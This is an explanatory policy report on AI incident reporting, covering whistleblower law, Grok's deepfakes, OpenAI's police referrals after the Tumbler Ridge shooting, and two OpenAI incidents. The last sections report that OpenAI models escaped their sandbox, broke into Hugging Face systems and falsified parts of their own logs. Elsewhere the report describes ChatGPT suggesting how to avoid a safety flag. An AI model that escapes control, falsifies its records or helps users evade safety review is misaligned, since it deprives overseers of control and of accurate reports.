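Employees may know about a danger long before anyone outside the company, but speaking up can cost them money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter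 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that California already protected all employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 created new legal duties for companies, so this protection would also cover an accountant who reports that her employer hid a critical safety incident from the state.

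Only *covered employees* have protection when they warn of a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. SB 53 defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

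Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but not with anyone a report accuses. This would make it harder for a board to claim that it did not know about a problem.

Retaliation is difficult to prove, because a company can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Under SB 53, a covered employee who sues only has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same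 anyway.

Critics say late changes left too few people with these rights. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protections to employees in safety roles. AI companies often have more contractors than employees, and LawAI notes that they rely on contractors for safety testing. The Public Press found the final protections weaker than federal laws for aviation, car and rail workers, which also protect contractors and cover any safety hazard.

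The amendments also narrowed the kinds of problem that employees can report. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, said that companies feared for their trade secrets and that too many people might use the protections unfairly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a bold step because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. Asked whether employees could report a danger before it caused harm, he said he thought they could, "before or after". He could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved.

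The law supports Wiener on timing, because a covered employee can warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt and needs only reasonable cause, not proof. The critics are right about contractors and the threshold, which is the same as for companies' reports. A safety engineer who believes that a chatbot encourages suicidal users could count on protection only if the company had broken a law, because deaths after separate conversations are not a "single incident". The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages.

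New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which covers any danger to public health or safety that an employee reasonably believes to be substantial and specific. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply a similar standard to AI workers nationwide. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on them when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

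### Few companies publish results

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish how many reports they receive about their chatbots, what share they act on, how long that takes or whether the same failures happen again. Users might want this information before relying on a report channel. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford University group that tracks AI transparency regularly carried out incident reports. The companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year.

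The best measurements concern posts, not private chats, on X, the social network into which xAI has built its chatbot Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which researchers tested X's channels for reporting sexual images shared without consent. X quickly removed the images they reported as copyright infringements, but within three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as abuse. This is probably because a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable for the infringement. Reporting infringement helps only people who own the copyright, and many victims do not.

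X has since accepted targets for handling reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content. Organisations had told Ofcom that they could not tell whether X had received or acted on their reports (Ofcom, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*, X committed to reviewing such posts within 24 hours on average, assessing at least 85% within 48 hours and sending Ofcom performance data every quarter.

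The first quarterly report arrived in October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, reviews had become faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content. A company can meet a speed target by rejecting reports quickly. To detect this, a regulator needs to know what the reviewers decided and check a sample of their decisions.

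### The Grok images of January 2026

In December 2025, xAI gave Grok new tools for editing images on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person, and the edited picture would appear publicly in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo, generate the image privately and post it elsewhere.

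Outside researchers documented the problem within days. AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and Computer Weekly reported that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, later estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks, some showing children.

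Parkin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* that, by early January, a post from Grok had referred to "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing". It is unclear whether anyone at xAI had approved the post. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. Two days later, Britain's data protection regulator said it had received complaints and also contacted X and xAI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

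On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. One researcher cited by Fontana and colleagues argues that the limit earned money from the feature without addressing the risk. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Late on 14 January, nine days after Ofcom's first contact, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users.

Public and regulatory pressure seems to have influenced xAI more than individual reports did. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) linked xAI's restrictions on Grok to concerns among regulators around the world, and *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) linked them to a global backlash. There appears to be no public figure for how many victims had first used X's report form, or how many of the images they reported were removed by X. Complaints still mattered because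 they helped bring in regulators who could demand answers.

The fix was incomplete. On 15 January, Taylor Wessing noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. Fontana and colleagues then collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They used an AI model and human reviewers to examine roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 1,500 of these, or 3%, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, and such images appeared throughout the period.

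This figure shows that the failure continued at a steady rate after xAI publicly announced a remedy, but it can't show how much the January restrictions helped because nobody had measured the same thing before them. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, who can rarely attract as much press attention as celebrities. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

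*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Canadian policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy that discusses the Grok images, warns against putting reporting first and neglecting earlier design decisions. Even a perfect report button would have come too late for the people in those images. A working restriction on the editing tool prevents thousands of images that would otherwise have to be reported and removed one at a time.

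Ofcom can investigate how X handled the images that users shared there, but in February it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content and its duties on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

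## What do providers do when a conversation signals danger?

When someone tells a chatbot about a planned attack, often only the provider can notice, whereas anyone on X could see the Grok images and complain about them. In most countries, the provider then decides how to respond under its own rules.

### From a flag to a call to police

Usually, a classifier first flags a conversation for signs of danger. The flag may cause the chatbot to show a helpline number. It may also lead to *escalation*, in which the company passes the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account or alert the police.

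OpenAI treats a danger to the user differently from a danger to other people. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT to direct users who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI does not automatically refer these cases to the police because it wants to respect users' privacy. The rules for minors are stricter. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a warning if reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company would contact the authorities if harm was imminent and it could not reach the parents.

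When a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers. Under the 2025 rules, which Futurism quoted, the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, states more firmly that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

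Anthropic described a similar first step for Claude in December 2025. A small model scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and if it finds any, the user sees a banner with links to helplines. This step needs no human reviewer and reveals nothing to outsiders, so a mistake does little harm, whereas a mistaken call to the police can bring armed officers to someone's door. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would deal with hoaxers who pose as someone else and type threats to get that person raided.

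### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged messages from Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that included references to gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and some safety staff wanted to do so, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Osman (2026), *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*. The company decided the messages showed no credible or imminent planning. It banned the account and did not tell anyone outside the company.

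Van Rootselaar opened a second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones reviewed large parts of both accounts and found long violent fantasies about mass killings and discussions of firearms and explosives. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but Follman reports that it also suggested how to avoid another flag. OpenAI has not told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

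On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the attack, about eight months after banning it.

OpenAI's classifier flagged the danger in June 2025, but people then decided not to act on the warning. They may have correctly applied their rule, which required credible and imminent planning. Such a rule excludes many people who are dangerous but undecided, and a user can describe gun violence at length without naming a place or a date. The ban did little to reduce the danger because opening a new account takes minutes, and it left OpenAI's reviewers with less to look at until they connected the two accounts.

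### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Artificial Intelligence Minister Evan Solomon said he was disappointed that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures" (paNOW, *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, 2026). Within days, OpenAI promised to revise its policy on when to contact the police and to set up points of contact with Canadian police forces. It also said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's messages under its new protocol (Osman, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, 2026). In the spring, Altman wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

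The main change is in what OpenAI counts as credible. In April, the company described its criteria as flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Reviewers can therefore refer a case that lacks all three. OpenAI also says it has become better at detecting banned users who return. Outsiders cannot check whether reviewers now decide differently, because the company has not published its criteria in enough detail to apply them to a conversation.

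OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists them:

- ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.
- It will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse if the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence.
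- OpenAI is working on applying those stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent.
- ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the figure has no baseline. Any increase could be due to the new criteria, better detection or more users. It would be more informative to know how many flags reviewers read to make those referrals, and in how many cases the police found a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which could include both figures.

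### The lawsuits

British Columbia's government and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September 2026, after the government had failed to get the chat history from the company. The plaintiffs bring eight claims under California law. Parminder Kumar Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) explains that the central claim rests on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company. Survivors and victims' families are also suing.

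California imposes a similar duty on psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim. The duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it has no such duty.

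OpenAI's position has some merit. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and sees a few dozen people, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But its reviewers had read some of Van Rootselaar's messages and considered them serious enough for a ban. The plaintiffs can argue that a company takes on more responsibility if it chooses to monitor conversations and finds something alarming than if it doesn't monitor them at all.

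OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. These figures support its claim that the model often behaved as intended, but it is unclear why so many refusals did not lead to another human review. Counting refusals by user could have provided a warning.

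The public may soon be able to judge some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, for which the parties must propose narrow redactions. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs sealed. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for that. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

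### Flags before a teenager's suicide

In an earlier lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that no human intervened after the company's systems flagged a user's messages. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

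In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid bypassing safety measures.

If the parents' figures are right, the choice of threshold mattered less than what the system counted. A reviewer who saw only messages that scored above 90% would still have seen 23, and any one of them could have prompted a look at the rest. A tenfold rise in flags within four months is also a stronger signal than any single score.

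OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025, makes a related allegation in a suit she filed in June 2026. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* reports her claim that ChatGPT at first told Alice to seek help, but later echoed her distrust of helplines and said they could "feel downright dangerous". No court had tested the allegations at that time, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. Such a conversation would still count as a success in a tally of crisis referrals like the one California will require under SB 243.

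OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is now more than a year old, and OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, so a small change in method can change the result considerably.

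OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave the desired kind of reply in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But with more than a million people a week having conversations about suicide, even a 1% failure rate would affect over 10,000 of them each week.

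### Why most alarms about attacks are false

People who plan attacks are much harder to identify than people with suicidal thoughts because they are far rarer. Suppose a chat service has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is better than any real classifier is likely to do. Trained reviewers then read every flagged conversation, keep all the true cases, and dismiss 99.9% of the false alarms.

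| Stage | People planning an attack | Other people | Share who are planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Referred to the police | 99 | About 1,000 | About 9% |

Even with these generous assumptions, ten out of eleven referrals concern somebody who was not planning an attack. Reviewing a million flags at five minutes per conversation also takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people. If the classifier produced that many flags every week, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

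The result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms instead of 99.9%, the police receive about 10,000 mistaken referrals, and only 1% of referrals are correct. Reviewers could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence, but they would also dismiss some of the 99 true cases. OpenAI's rule in June 2025 required strong evidence, and its reviewers dismissed Van Rootselaar's case.

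The same classifier would do much better with suicide risk. If 0.15% of a billion users show signs of suicidal planning, it would correctly flag about 1.49 million people and wrongly flag about one million. Roughly 60% of the flags would be right, and the people wrongly flagged would get a helpline message they didn't need. A company can reasonably automate helpline messages, but it needs people to decide when to call the police.

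A referral can be useful even if the person had no plan. Someone who is fixated on killing and owns a gun may need a visit from a mental health team, and that visit would count as an error in the example's 9% figure. But the thousand might also include a novelist, a frightened student or a teenager making a tasteless joke.

### Should the law require providers to warn the police?

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said after the attack that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. He wants the federal government to set a threshold at which AI companies must report to the police. He thinks this would also protect the companies, because they could answer privacy complaints by saying they had followed the law. Solomon said he expects companies to report credible warning signs quickly when public safety is at stake, not just review them internally. In September, the province's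 attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The case for a legal duty is partly about who should decide. In June 2025, a private company weighed a Canadian town's safety against a user's privacy without any Canadian authority knowing. A legal threshold would apply to every provider, and a court could check afterwards whether a company had complied.

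Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, agrees that a reporting duty should be considered. She believes the police should investigate if a company has real concerns about a threat, even if it is not imminent. But she calls a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable", because the police could not handle the volume and much of the reported behaviour would be harmless. The Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) reports that she also expects a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it already had. If she is right, a narrow duty might not have changed the decision about Van Rootselaar's account.

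In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to the monitoring that a duty to report would require. He compares chatbot prompts to search queries, text messages and emails, which have privacy safeguards against proactive monitoring. Canada's government proposed rapid mandatory reports to the police in a 2021 consultation on social media, but dropped the idea after critics warned that companies would report too much and become agents of law enforcement. Geist would instead make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

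Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, fears that a government that can demand personal information will always find another good reason to do so. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the government on online safety, accepts the privacy concerns as legitimate but replies that companies already monitor conversations, on terms the public does not know.

Owen's point weakens the privacy objection to a narrow duty that covers only what reviewers have already read and judged dangerous, but it does not answer the objection to a broader duty. If a company faces a fine for each threat it misses and no penalty for mistaken reports, it will tell its reviewers to refer whenever they are in doubt. In the example above, this could easily turn a thousand mistaken referrals into ten thousand. A workable duty would need a threshold that reviewers can apply consistently and a way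 for police to tell companies which referrals were useful.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill covers chatbots as well as social media, but it does not require companies to report anyone to the police.

Section 51 requires the service to "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct them to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that a human being must be available at that moment, so an automated crisis service is not enough. It is uncertain how much this would have helped in Tumbler Ridge. A user who presents violence as fiction has arguably not expressed an intention, and someone set on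 an attack can ignore a helpline.

Canada's Bill C-34 relies on transparency about when chatbot companies notify the police. Companies would have to publish digital safety plans that disclose their criteria, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another force, along with how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. A later review of the law would consider whether to make notification mandatory.

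Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026) welcomes this approach to the police but criticises the bill's vague scope. The bill covers any chatbot *capable* of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, which by his reading includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It exempts systems that serve only certain purposes, but the regulations that will define those purposes do not yet exist. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a campaign group, is concerned about section 51 itself. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, it argues that the obligations and penalties will limit what users can realistically discuss. The regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could fine companies up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences.

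The bill is still before Parliament. On 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. But the regulator would take about 18 months to set up, so it might not be ready until late 2028 even if Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027.

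### An older duty: reports of child abuse material

Since the late 1990s, American law has required online services to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes them to the responsible police force. Companies do not have to search for the material, partly because a company that searched on the government's orders could count as a government agent under the constitutional rules on searches. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. Providers must also preserve the contents of each report for a year so that routine deletion does not destroy the evidence.

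NCMEC publishes the number of reports each year, broken down by company. It received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Abuse did not necessarily fall by as much, because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about the same event, and it counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. Some services had also introduced encryption that prevents them from seeing what users send.

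Such counts are difficult to interpret. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, but in that time ChatGPT gained many users, more of OpenAI's products accepted images, and the company expanded its capacity to review them. The public can at least see that the number changed and ask why, but for threats of violence, OpenAI has so far published only one rounded figure, covering a single quarter.

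Child abuse material is also easier to report accurately than a threat. Possessing it is a crime, so reviewers only have to recognise it, and software can match known images. To report a planned attack, they have to predict what someone will do. Mistakes happen even with images. The New York Times described in 2022 how Google had reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

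The volume of reports is a problem for the police too. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that officers were overwhelmed and struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked the details needed to judge this. The threat of a fine gives companies much more reason to send reports than to spend time making them useful.

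A clearinghouse can combine reports about the same person from several companies and send them to the right police force. For threats of violence, it could also identify a user who was banned by one chatbot and moved to another, which no single provider can detect. But it would hold sensitive records about many people who had committed no crime, so it would need strict limits on what it kept and for how long. Bill C-34 would instead leave companies to contact the police directly.

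## What happened when reporting duties were tested?

Two incidents at OpenAI show how reporting duties work in practice. In March 2023, a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' personal data to strangers, and Italy's data protection authority later fined the company, partly for failing to notify it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face during internal testing, but California's reporting law did not apply. The table traces each event from record to correction.

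| Question | ChatGPT leak, 2023 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the event recorded? | Yes, well enough to identify the affected users | Mostly, though agents falsified parts of their logs |
| Did anyone notice it? | A user, almost seven hours after it began | Hugging Face, days before OpenAI made the connection |
| Did anyone report it? | OpenAI told the Irish regulator, but not the Italian one | OpenAI disclosed it without a duty to do so under California law |
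| Did anyone judge it? | The Italian authority did, but a court annulled its decision | Not yet, as California's lawsuit is pending |
| Did anything change? | OpenAI fixed the fault that day, and an urgent order led to wider privacy changes | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but the reporting threshold appears unchanged |

### The 2023 leak went to the wrong regulator

From about 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some people other users' chats and account details. A user reported the malfunction to OpenAI at 7:50 a.m. The most detailed public account is *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision on the case by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The exposed data included names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. The leak affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers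 who were active in those nine hours, including up to 440 people in Italy.

OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library and corrected it the same day. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, it also sent a patch to the library's maintainers. Its logs then allowed it to identify the users whose data strangers might have seen, but OpenAI checked the logs only after a user had complained.

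OpenAI notified Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, and gave the number of people affected in each EU country. The next day it wrote to the affected users and published an account of the leak. It did not notify the Garante, which opened its inquiry after reading about the leak in the press.

In its defence, OpenAI said it had been about to open an Irish subsidiary. Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, a company with its main EU establishment in one country deals mostly with that country's regulator, which cooperates with the others. OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the report on. It also considered the risk to users low.

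The Garante rejected this defence because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU on 23 March. The subsidiary was created a day later, and the Irish regulator did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until February 2024. Without an EU establishment, OpenAI should have notified the authority of every EU country with affected users. This seems the better reading of the law, though OpenAI had given a European regulator the facts in time. The Irish regulator sent OpenAI questions on 13 April, three weeks after the notification. By then the Garante had imposed and conditionally suspended a ban on ChatGPT's use of Italians' data.

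### Only 2% of the fine was for failing to notify

The Garante announced its €15 million fine in December 2024, 21 months after the leak. Most of it had nothing to do with the leak:

- €9 million was for training models without first documenting a legal basis, informing people poorly about the use of their data, and failing to check users' ages;
- €5.68 million was for not carrying out a public information campaign as the Garante had ordered;
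- €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante.

The Garante rated the failure to notify as low in severity because few Italians were affected, the data was not of a specially protected kind, OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly, and it had at least told another regulator. The fine for this failure was about 0.03% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of €948 million, and less than 2% of the maximum the GDPR allows for this infringement. Citing the full €15 million as the fine for the missed notification therefore greatly overstates the penalty.

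In its charges, the Garante had also taken OpenAI's message to users as a sign that the company considered the risk high, since the GDPR requires such a message only in high-risk cases. OpenAI replied that it had written to users voluntarily. The final decision did not rate the leak as serious, but the charge could still make another company's lawyers hesitate to warn users when the law doesn't clearly require it.

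### A court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had to notify

OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court. In March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings in January 2024, but held that it should have handed over the unfinished case once the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on 15 February. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body through which the national regulators coordinate. Under that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead regulator unless the old one has reached a final decision.

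The Garante had argued that this rule covers only continuing infringements. It said the missed deadline in March 2023 was a past infringement, so the case should stay with the regulator that was competent at the time. The court disagreed, partly because the Board had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which implies that it can arise with others. The court also objected that, under that reading, a regulator would have to classify an infringement before knowing whether it was allowed to examine the case.

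OpenAI listed ten grounds of appeal, including one about the duty to notify. The Tribunale di Roma upheld the first and did not examine the other nine, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law by telling only the Irish regulator.

*Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and sees an enforcement gap around product launches. A company could launch in Europe without an establishment there, break the rules, and open an office before any national regulator finishes its case. The gap is smaller if the new lead regulator takes on the case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to do so, but no Irish decision on the leak appears to be public. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up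 the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". There is no public sign that the Garante has appealed.

The Garante's urgent order had much more effect than its fine. The order, issued on 30 March 2023, ten days after the leak, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspended it on 11 April on nine conditions, and by the end of that month OpenAI said it had met the seven that were already due. OpenAI had added a privacy notice about training, a way to object to that training, and an age check. None of these changes would have prevented the leak, but press coverage of the leak had led the Garante to examine the whole service.

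The AI Act avoids this confusion for the most capable models by giving them a single regulator, but providers of high-risk systems may still have to work out which national authority is responsible.

### Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

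The state's later lawsuit gives a less favourable account of what OpenAI should have noticed. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

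OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct much of the event, even though some agents falsified parts of their activity logs. It published a technical report and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate. But OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and corrected the failure.

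The public therefore learned a lot from the outside investigation about what the agents did and much less about what OpenAI's managers did. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can choose its own questions, but here OpenAI, the company under examination, had chosen them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, praised the researchers' report but said there was still an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

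### The words that kept the intrusion out of SB 53

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

SB 53 covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if the loss causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the intrusion hurt anyone. The law's category of catastrophic risk does include autonomous cyberattacks, but nobody has reported harm on the scale that category requires.

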